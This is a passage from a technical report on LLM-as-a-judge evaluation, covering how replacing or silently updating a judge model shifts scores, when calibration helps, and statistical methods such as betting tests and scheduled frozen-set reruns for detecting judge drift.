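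### Three replacements of an open-weight judge

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They used 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified weaknesses. The frozen set of 48 proposals, which the paper calls anchors, contained 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed the pool.

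The judges were neighbouring versions from three open-weight model families. Zhang and Yang fixed the exact weights of each judge so that no provider could change it during the study. They also preregistered the study, locking the prompts, settings and analysis code before each of its six stages. They logged 17 later amendments.

The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals, also in SD.

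| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the frozen set | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

In two of the three pairs, the newer judge was clearly more lenient, so newer judges are not always harsher, but three pairs are too few to show which direction is more common. Gemma's shift is uncertain because its interval on the pool ran from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and its result on the frozen set was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

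Gemma's average change was small because shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of the pool that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the best third. A team that saw only the average might conclude that almost nothing had changed.

The new version of Mistral could no longer tell most proposals apart. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 86% of pairs were tied. Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would replace about 70% of the old selection, so a turnover of 59% is not much better than chance.

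Yet the new Mistral model seems to have understood the proposals. All 252 pool outputs that Zhang and Yang checked were readable, and the written explanations differed from one proposal to the next. When the prompt asked for a list of defects instead of a score, the new version separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version did. The model failed at the final step of converting its assessment into a number.

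Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped somewhat, raising the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old model. In a separate test on 48 pieces of code, the new model's scores didn't collapse into a narrow range, although they were 0.79 SD more lenient than the old model's. A team with this problem should therefore try another prompt before rejecting the model, and should always test on the kind of cases it evaluates.

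Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap between newer and older judges arose because the newer ones knew more about the research. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on 128 proposals. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD (interval −0.04 to 0.16), and irrelevant notes had at least as much effect. The relevant notes covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had found, so notes written by experts might still narrow the gap.

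### Separating a version change from sampling noise

Some of this reshuffling would have happened without a new version. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, so the same judge gives somewhat different scores on a second run. Zhang and Yang therefore had all six judges score the pool again. They compared the orderings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

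| | Old judge, run twice | New judge, run twice | Old judge against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

In all three families, the old and new judges' scores agreed less with each other than repeated scores from either judge did, so changing the version reordered the proposals. For Qwen, the extra disagreement is small. For Mistral, much of the disagreement comes from the old judge's own inconsistency. The new judge's 0.76 looks good only because it keeps giving the same score.

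Changing the version replaced more of the top 30% than a rerun did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These differences imply total turnovers of about 38%, 52% and 34%, but the earlier table gives 37%, 39% and 59%. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction, especially for Mistral, where most of the selection depends on how ties are broken.

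### What calibration repaired

Zhang and Yang then tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight-line formula. When fitted on the whole pool, the formula reduced the spread of the differences between individual old and new scores by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

For Qwen, that figure makes calibration look worse than it is. The differences between versions correlated at only 0.25 from one run to the next, so most of the spread was noise that no formula could have removed. Gemma's differences correlated at 0.81, so they were real and repeatable, but the formula still missed almost all of them, as expected if the order had changed.

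The average was easier to correct. When Zhang and Yang fitted the formula on 40 to 80 proposals drawn from the pool, it typically removed about three quarters or more of Qwen's average shift, but usually less than two thirds of Gemma's. An earlier attempt with 24 proposals from the frozen set failed for both families. The old Gemma judge had scored all 24 between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to fit a slope, so calibration cases should cover the whole scale.

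Sunkavalli's results show the same contrast between averages and individual scores. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays almost entirely removed the false 133-point decline, with a typical error of about seven points. But the typical error on a single essay, averaged over the 12 judge models, fell only from 191 points to 160. After correction, one severe judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark.

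A changed order can also be an improvement. Gemma 4 was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, as a judge that distinguishes them better would be. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team might well want to use Gemma 4, but it couldn't put Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's scores on the same chart.

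### A compatibility test before the switch

Zhang and Yang turned these findings into a test that takes about 200 grading calls. For example, scoring 48 frozen cases twice with each judge takes 192. The team asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores have the same value, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
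| Has the order changed? | Tau between old and new is lower than each judge's tau with itself | Rescore the old cases, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The judges disagree on more than 10% of cases about whether the score reaches the pass mark | Calibrate on the frozen set |

The order matters because calibration can hide the more serious problems. For example, a judge that gives nearly everything a 7 can have the right average after correction.

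Scores clustering on one value are a more reliable sign of lost resolution than low separation. The 93% of scores on one value was unmistakable, but Mistral's separation of 0.24 was close to the 0.30 limit and fell below it in only about half of the new samples Zhang and Yang drew from the frozen set. For judges that had kept their resolution, 16 to 24 cases were usually enough to reach the same verdict as all 48, as long as the sample included both sound and flawed cases.

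The question about order is too strict as written. Every open-weight pair in the study shows that warning sign, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a shifted origin and use as an example of successful calibration. A team that followed the table literally would almost never reach the third question. Teams should decide beforehand how much reordering beyond noise they can accept, for instance how many extra pass/fail verdicts may change.

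Zhang and Yang later applied the same limits for separation and pass-mark disagreement to two pairs of commercial models, but left out the question about order.

GPT-5.5 scored the frozen set 0.45 SD more strictly than GPT-5.4. Separation fell from 3.52 to 3.11, which is still high, but the two models disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 12.5% of cases, so the test result was to calibrate. On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was larger, at 0.73 SD, and pass/fail disagreement reached 33%. Calibrating on the frozen set cut that disagreement to 19%. Here too, the order of the proposals changed by more than noise, since tau on the frozen set was 0.85 between the versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 within them.

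Replacing DeepSeek's V4 Flash with the more capable V4 Pro made scores 0.42 SD more lenient and improved separation. The two models disagreed about the pass mark in 16.7% of cases. The test again indicated calibration, but nobody checked that recommendation on the pool.

The 12.5% for GPT was six proposals out of 48. If there had been four, the test would have found nothing to correct. The frozen set also understated the GPT shift and overstated Gemma's, so a result near a limit needs a larger sample of ordinary cases.

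Little evidence supports the limits. Zhang and Yang formalised them after seeing data from the three open-weight pairs, which leaves only the two commercial pairs as independent checks. Nearly all the results concern research proposals, and Qwen showed no clear shift in the code test. A support team can use the same questions but should set its own limits.

### Whether newer judge models grade better

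A team might accept a break in its scores if newer or larger judges were reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested eight judge models: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, as well as larger samples from PandaLM and Chatbot Arena and 200 items from Judge's Verdict.

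Eighteen McNemar tests, nine per family, compared neighbouring models, with a correction for the number of tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 gave a clear gain, raising accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improving it on Chatbot Arena. None of the MiniMax updates made a detectable difference, and the largest change in accuracy between neighbouring releases was 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%.

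On PandaLM, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753, well below the human ceiling of 0.920, so the judges still had room to improve. On the Judge's Verdict items, the best judge had already passed the human ceiling, so those labels may be too noisy to reveal a better judge.

Position bias also persisted. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release in the study, changed 14.7%. A team that uses pairwise comparisons should run them in both orders with any new judge.

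These tests compare how often each judge is right. Two judges can each be right 80% of the time and still disagree on up to 40% of two-way comparisons, so a finding of no difference in accuracy doesn't mean a team can swap them freely.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, looked at the individual grades. They kept the prompts fixed and had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama rate a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model rate the passage against a set of questions, like a rubric.

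Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human labels on the 2019 test set from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the rubric prompt. A team therefore has to test the new model with the prompt it will use.

Across both test years, GPT-5 mini misgraded some passages under the direct prompt that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly. Yu and colleagues report these passages as 28.0% of the older model's correct grades, but overall agreement fell by about 21 points, which is more than that share would allow, so the figure must be a share of all passages. That would be nearly half of the passages the older model had graded correctly.

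A new judge model can misgrade passages that the old one graded correctly, even if it agrees with people more often on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 but misgraded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Small updates can introduce far fewer of these errors. With the direct prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash misgraded 2.3% of the passages that 3.7 Flash had graded correctly.

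Yu and colleagues then had a language model classify these losses in the Gemini Flash family. In 18.3% of those under the rubric prompt, the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning, much like Mistral's failure on the research proposals. The researchers checked only 50 of the classifications themselves.

Changing the judge can also have very little effect. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same stored answers and agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. At least some of the questions had true/false or lettered answers, which leave a judge little to interpret.

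Comparisons between whole systems are often safer than comparisons between individual cases, because many errors cancel out in an average. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a paper on building tests for AI agents, reports that a grader from another model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents identically. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on compiler code, a second judge raised models' scores by 1.21 to 6.67 points and left the top three in the same order. Unequal increases can reverse the order of models with close scores, and some lower-ranked neighbours did change places. Anyone using a fixed pass mark would have to reset it in both cases.

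### Choosing a successor before the old judge shuts down

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the judge model in evaluator 2.1.6. Providers usually leave some time to prepare. OpenAI, for example, keeps a deprecated model available until its shutdown date. Before that date, the team should run the old evaluator twice on the frozen set. If six of the 200 verdicts differ between the two runs, a replacement model has to change more than six verdicts for the difference to exceed the noise.

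The team then compares candidates on the tuning set. The next version from the same family is a sensible first choice, because Zhang and Yang found that switching families was generally more disruptive, with shifts of up to 1.6 SD. An older, cheaper model from the same family is riskier. Yu and colleagues found that going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost correct grades on 21.8% of passages, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade.

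Only the chosen successor goes on to the frozen set. Here are two results it might produce there.

| | Old judge | A stricter successor | A successor that reorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 74% | 64% | 73.5% |
| Verdicts changed from pass to fail | | 22 | 15 |
| Verdicts changed from fail to pass | | 2 | 14 |
| Disagreement with the specialists | 14% | 12% | 15.5% |
| Sensitivity | 92.9% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
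| Specificity | 70% | 90% | 68.3% |

The successor that reorders changes 29 verdicts, almost evenly in both directions, so the pass rate would hardly move, but results for particular kinds of question may no longer be comparable. Someone who watched only the pass rate would prefer this successor. The stricter one would make the assistant appear ten points worse, but nearly all of its changes are in the same direction, and it catches far more bad replies.

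The team can decide in this order:

1. Reject a successor that can't tell good replies from bad ones. Zhang and Yang's limit of half the scores on one value doesn't work for pass/fail grades, since the old judge passes 74% of replies when it is working normally. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is a better measure. It is 0.63 for the old judge, 0.77 for the stricter successor and 0.60 for the one that reorders.
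2. Compare the errors that the successor fixes with the ones it introduces, and reject it if it introduces clearly more. The stricter successor fixes 14 and introduces 10, a split that would often arise by chance. The team should still read the ten replies, in case they all concern refunds.
3. If the number of changed verdicts is within the noise, switch, raise the grader number and continue the chart.
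4. If it is above the noise, rescore the old replies with the successor and draw the whole chart from its grades.
5. If no successor passes the first two checks, keep the old judge until it shuts down. After that, have specialists grade a weekly sample until a suitable judge is available.

If only the scale's origin has moved, calibration would be enough in principle. But rescoring 18,000 replies costs about $33 at the price in the previous section, and it works whether the origin or the order of the replies has changed.

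Every period on the chart has to be rescored with the new judge. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, changed the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to four older result files changed 77 of 800 outcomes, in both directions, and reversed the order of two models. A chart that mixes rescored months with months scored by the old judge could show the same kind of false reversal.

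If the old replies are gone, the team can use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct each judge's pass rate for that judge's error rates. Suppose the old judge passed 74% of replies in its last week and its stricter successor passed 60% in its first. The raw pass rate fell 14 points, but the corrected rates are 70% and about 65%. Each corrected rate has a wide margin of error, so the five-point difference isn't established.

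A team that replaces its judge model can start a new series of scores and leave the old one unchanged. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does this by using a single panel of judges for all the results in each version of its leaderboard. Models that can no longer be run keep their old scores, labelled with the version of the panel that gave them.

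## Detecting a judge that changes without notice

A provider can also change the judge model without notice, so the team cannot test the new one first. The first sign may be an alarm that the support assistant's scores are falling, which could mean that the assistant got worse or the judge got stricter. A team that guesses wrong will either withdraw a good release or ignore a real decline. A judge that becomes more lenient is harder to notice, because higher scores set off no alarm and can hide a decline in the assistant's quality.

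Rented models seem to change fairly often. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each being one model served by one provider. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nine came from the 14 endpoints at Fireworks, a hosting company, and none from OpenAI's 19. All but three involved open-weight models, so renting one doesn't give the stability of running a saved copy. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The study doesn't show whether any of the changes would have affected grades.

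Even a dated model name may not protect the team from an unannounced change of judge. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that Google had redirected requests for a Gemini model dated 03-25 to one dated 05-06 without announcing it.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

Regrading cases from the frozen set can reveal a changed judge, because the replies and their human scores stay the same. However, regrading some of them every day and testing the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones for significance makes a false alarm more likely over time, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise one on every run. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly this risk grows when researchers repeat a 5% test on accumulating data.

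| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. Ten tests at about 1% each carry a total false-positive risk of 5%. Researchers have to decide in advance how many tests to run, which suits a clinical trial but not a monitor that runs indefinitely. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes the same problem of repeated testing at companies that compare two versions of a website and check the result continuously.

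In a study of judge monitoring, Li ran a z-test, a standard test of whether an average has moved, at the 5% level after every regraded frozen case, up to 240 times per stream. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. These rates are higher than Pocock's table would suggest, probably because the test used only a rolling window of recent cases, which created more opportunities for an extreme result by chance.

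### Evidence that multiplies

A betting test avoids this problem. Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair, and a sceptic starts with one unit of play money. Before each toss, the sceptic bets a fifth of the money on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies the money by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the sceptic can't expect to gain. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the money typically grows by about 6% per toss and reaches 20 units after about 50 tosses.

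The sceptic's money measures the evidence against the claim. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) sets out this interpretation and stresses that the sceptic must declare each bet before seeing the outcome. The size of the bet can depend on earlier tosses.

With a fair coin, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. If one sceptic in ten reached 20 and stopped there, those sceptics alone would bring the average to at least 2, but with fair bets the average can't exceed 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Anyone can therefore check the money after every toss and stop at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of no more than 5%. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*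 (2024) had already used one to detect changes in how language models behave.

### Mixing frozen cases into the stream

Li applies the betting test to the judge. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole frozen set, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human scores as a baseline. Then, after every fifth new case, the software picks a frozen case at random and has the current judge score it again. A judge that has always been somewhat lenient doesn't set off an alarm, because the test checks only for a change from the baseline gap.

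All scores run from 0 to 1. To keep the gap in the same range, Li rescales it:

rescaled gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree. The support evaluator's leniency of four percentage points gives a baseline of (0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.52.

Two separate bets run for each criterion, one that the judge has become harsher and one that it has become more lenient. Each frozen case multiplies the evidence by

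1 + bet × (baseline − rescaled gap), for a harsher judge

1 + bet × (rescaled gap − baseline), for a more lenient one

If the judge hasn't changed, the rescaled gap equals the baseline on average, so the multiplier averages 1, as with the fair coin.

With five criteria there are ten bets, and each could raise a false alarm. Li divides the error budget equally among them. A budget of 10% leaves 1% for each bet, and the alarm goes off when any bet reaches 100. In general, the threshold is twice the number of criteria divided by the error budget.

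As an idealised example, suppose the judge starts giving 0.75 to cases that humans scored 0.50. The rescaled gap is (0.75 − 0.50 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. With a baseline of 0.52 and a bet of 1, each frozen case multiplies the evidence for a more lenient judge by 1 + (0.625 − 0.52) = 1.105.

| Frozen cases since the change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 46 | 98.8 |
| 47 | 109.2 |

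The alarm goes off at the 47th frozen case. At one frozen case for every five new ones, 235 new cases have gone by.

A larger bet would be faster but riskier. With the largest bet allowed here, 1/0.52 or 1.92, the evidence would reach 100 after 26 cases. But if the judge gave 0 to a case that humans scored 1, the multiplier would be 0, and the evidence would stay at 0 from then on. Li's software sets each bet by dividing the average deviation of earlier gaps from the baseline by their average squared deviation, so the bet is large when the deviations are consistent and small when they are mostly noise.

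Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the judge's scores rise by 0.07, the rescaled gap rises by 0.035, and detection at a bet of 1 takes 134 frozen cases, or 670 new ones.

Pass/fail grades also slow the test down. Suppose the stricter successor from the previous section, which lowered the pass rate from 74% to 64%, had arrived unannounced. For a single pass/fail grade, the evidence only has to reach a threshold of 20, but even with the best fixed bet this would typically take about 80 frozen cases, because the judge still agrees with the specialists on 88% of them and each agreement adds very little evidence.

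### Deciding whether the product or the judge changed

Li's main monitor tracks the scores of new cases. A cheap judge model grades every case, and an expensive one grades a sample. A second set of bets then tests whether quality has fallen for any criterion and topic. The monitor raises an alarm if the product gets worse or if the expensive judge becomes harsher.

Changes to the product can't affect the frozen cases, so these cases can be used to tell the two explanations apart. If the gap on the frozen cases moves, the evaluator must have changed, apart from a small risk of a false alarm. Li's rule compares the times of the two alarms.

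| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No change |
| Frozen cases only | Judge |
| Main monitor only | Product |
| Both, with the frozen-case alarm first or within the guard window after the main alarm | Judge |
| Both, with the frozen-case alarm later than that | Product |

The guard window is a waiting period after the main alarm, measured in new cases. It is needed because a harsher judge affects both sets of scores, and the main alarm may go off first. In one of Li's runs, the judge became harsher at position 300. The alarm on the frozen cases went off at position 735 and the main alarm at 1,098, so the change was correctly attributed to the judge. If the main alarm had gone off at 600 and the window had been 50 cases long, Li's rule would have wrongly attributed the change to the product.

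The team therefore has to regrade frozen cases often enough for their alarm to come in time. In one experiment, Li used only 50 frozen cases and inserted one after every 20 new cases, while the expensive judge graded 30% of new cases. When the judge became harsher, the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. In those runs, the monitor detected the change but explained it wrongly, which may be worse than giving no explanation, because engineers would look for a fault in a working product.

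A longer guard window also reduces these errors but adds a delay. With a window of 300 cases, a support team that receives 1,000 replies a week would wait about two days after an alarm before it could attribute the alarm to the assistant.

If the product and the judge both change, the verdict is "judge", because a changed judge makes the main monitor's result unreliable. After dealing with the new judge as the previous section describes, the team still has to check the product.

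### Li's experiments

Li built streams of 1,200 cases from two public datasets, using 1,498 items from each. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers that people rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts rated on four. The expensive judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each condition had 60 runs, any change came at position 300, and each of the two monitors had an error budget of 10%.

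In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the expensive judge. It scored more leniently, raising averages by up to 0.07 per criterion. Li calls this a silent version bump, but Flash is a smaller model from a different line, so a provider's routine update might well cause a smaller shift.

| Frozen cases | How often one appears | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | After every 20 new cases | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
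| 150 | After every 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | After every 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The number of frozen cases and their frequency changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The formula suggests frequency did, because the evidence grows with each regrading. At one in 20, the judge regraded 45 frozen cases between the change and the end of the stream, well short of the 134 in the calculation above. At one in five, it regraded 180, and detection took a median of 498 new cases on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR.

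This test provides little evidence about whether the rule identifies the right cause. The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have caused a false attribution to the product, as Li acknowledges.

In the second, harder test, Li kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the HelpSteer2 criteria and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. The judge changed in all 120 runs per dataset, and in half of them the product also got worse. The table shows how often the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause.

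| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 cases | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 cases | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the rule gave the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR, where the larger shift made the frozen cases react sooner. The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240 for TL;DR, which doesn't match its results table. However, in 53 of the 110 HelpSteer2 runs with correct verdicts, the product had also got worse. The verdict "judge" counts as correct in those runs, but a team that stopped investigating after it would have missed a real decline.

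When only the product got worse, the monitor detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in two of 60 runs on each dataset.

Li also compared three ways of testing the same regraded frozen cases. Page–Hinkley is a classical method that adds up deviations from the normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Li set that limit using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed.

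| | False alarms, HelpSteer2 / TL;DR | Detected the more lenient judge, HelpSteer2 / TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |

The betting test's 97% on HelpSteer2 is lower than the 60 of 60 reported earlier, probably because this comparison doesn't count two runs as detections, since the alarm went off before the judge changed. The z-test reacted much sooner, after a median of 130 new cases on HelpSteer2, compared with 498 for the betting test. It caught the change in 73% of runs, which were all 44 runs where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. But a team couldn't act on its alarms, because most unchanged streams set it off too.

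Li expresses cost as a fraction of the cost of having the expensive judge grade every new case. The cheap judge adds 0.125, the 30% sample 0.30 and the frozen cases 0.20. The measured total was about 0.64 with the shortest guard window, and with the longest it was 0.68 to 0.71 on HelpSteer2 and 0.63 to 0.73 on TL;DR. A cheaper configuration cost 0.21 but missed most declines in the product. The support team's evaluator already grades every reply, so Li's schedule would add 20% to its grading bill.

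### Limits of the method

The evidence comes from one author's simulations. Li built the streams from real answers and real judge scores, but chose when each change occurred and simulated the product's decline by selecting answers that the expensive judge had rated low and the cheap judge had rated high. All the scores were stored, so the same judge always gave a frozen case the same score. A live judge's scores would vary between calls, which should make small changes slower to detect.

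The betting test detects only changes in the average gap. One successor in the previous section changed 15 verdicts from pass to fail and 14 from fail to pass. Its rescaled gap would average 0.5175 instead of 0.52, and the test would need thousands of cases to detect the difference. Li also pools all topics when testing the frozen cases, so a judge that became harsher only on refund disputes would have to become much harsher on them before the average changed much.

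The human scores also have to remain valid. If they predate a policy change, correctly updating the judge's prompt will set off an alarm, while leaving the judge on the old policy will not.

Li's monitor probably also detects changes more slowly the longer it runs. In the experiments, the change came after 60 frozen cases. After a year of support replies there would be about 10,400, nearly all showing no deviation. If each bet depends on the average of all earlier gaps, a hundred shifted cases would hardly change that average, so the bets would stay close to zero.

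Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain why some slowing is hard to avoid. A monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm typically takes longer to react the later the change comes. They propose a different guarantee, a minimum average time before a false alarm. The calculation adds a new stake of one unit with every case:

new evidence = multiplier × (old evidence + 1)

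If the alarm threshold is 10,400, an unchanged judge will go on average at least 10,400 frozen cases, or a year for the support team, before a false alarm. In the idealised case above, a single bet of this kind, fixed at 1, would reach the threshold within 70 frozen cases of the change, even if the monitor had been running for years. A simpler option is to restart Li's test every month and accept a separate 10% risk each time.

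### A scheduled re-run of the whole frozen set

Many teams can regrade the whole frozen set on a schedule and compare each reply's new grade with its earlier one, instead of using a betting test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly recommends, for language-model applications in general, that teams run their test suites after any model update, even a minor one.

For the support team, this costs the same as Li's method. Regrading one frozen case for every five of the 1,000 weekly replies means 200 regradings a week, which covers the whole frozen set once. At 0.18 cents per request, the price used in the section on changing the rubric, that comes to about 36 cents a week.

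A full re-run also detects changes that the average gap hides. In the previous section, two runs of the old judge differed on six of 200 verdicts. The stricter successor changed 24 verdicts, and the one that reordered replies changed 29, so a single re-run would reveal either successor. A re-run compares each reply with itself, so differences between easy and hard replies don't add noise.

The team has to set an alarm limit that allows for repeated checks. Fifty-two independent weekly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 93% of years. If an unchanged judge gives different verdicts on an average of six replies per run, each independently of the others, the chance of 15 or more differences is about 0.14%, so a limit of 15 would cause a false alarm in at most 7% of years. That average comes from only one pair of runs, so the team should regrade the set several times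 at the start to measure the noise properly. If the true average were nine, a limit of 15 would cause a false alarm about twice a year.

The re-run has to use the complete evaluator, not just the judge model. The team also has to bypass any cache of earlier responses, or it will get its old grades back.

It makes sense to do the weekly run just before the team publishes that week's pass rate, and to regrade the set whenever the main monitor raises an alarm. Two hundred gradings take minutes, and if the verdicts match the earlier ones, the judge is unlikely to have caused the alarm. This avoids the race between two alarms and the wait for a guard window, though Li didn't compare the betting test with this alternative. The weekly run is still needed because a judge that has become more lenient may never set off an alarm.

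Between runs, a team can use a much cheaper check that needs no human scores. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token of output, and compared the average log probabilities over 24 requests with those over the next 24. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year. On small models they had deliberately altered, the method separated changed from unchanged versions with an AUC of 0.915. It can't show whether grades have changed, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the log probabilities it needs. If the check detects a change, that is a good reason to regrade the frozen set immediately.

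The weekly run is enough when people read the scores weekly and no software acts on them in between. If software uses the scores to block or withdraw a release within hours, the team needs to regrade more often but can still do so on a schedule. A service with 100,000 replies a day could regrade all 200 frozen cases every hour, which takes 4,800 gradings a day, compared with 20,000 under Li's schedule.

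A betting test is more useful when each grading is expensive, such as when the judge must read a long record of an agent's work. The team may be able to grade only a few frozen cases a day, and the test lets it combine the results over weeks without raising the false-alarm rate. The test also helps detect small shifts that stay below the limit in every run.

Neither approach can detect a loss of agreement caused by new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" even though the judge stays the same, and the next section deals with it. Detecting it requires fresh human scores. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that sends about 300 new items a week to at least three human raters and checks whether the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. A failed check leads to retuning, but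 people review the new rubric before it goes live and keep the old one in reserve. The judge passed every weekly check during a large online test. If it had failed one, the team would still have needed frozen cases to find out whether the judge or the items had changed.

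## Keeping the evaluator valid as the graded systems change

A weekly run on the frozen set can show that the evaluator still grades January's replies as it did in January. But by July the support assistant may run on a new model and write replies unlike any in the set. The evaluator can then misjudge the new replies while its agreement on the old ones stays at 86%.

For example, most of the January assistant's bad replies may have left out the next step, which is easy to notice. The July assistant nearly always gives a next step, and its bad replies state the wrong refund deadline in confident, fluent prose. To catch that error, the judge model has to compare the reply with the policy text, and it often misses the difference. The frozen set contains few such replies, so regrading it can't reveal the problem.

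### Judges trained on older answers

Some teams train a judge model on examples of grading instead of only prompting it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such judges work as the models they grade improve. They used questions from DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields. Both have answer keys, so the researchers didn't need human graders to identify correct answers.

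Nine language models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the four older, weaker models got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, and the five newer, stronger models got 42% to 50% right. The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. It scored a point only if it picked correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

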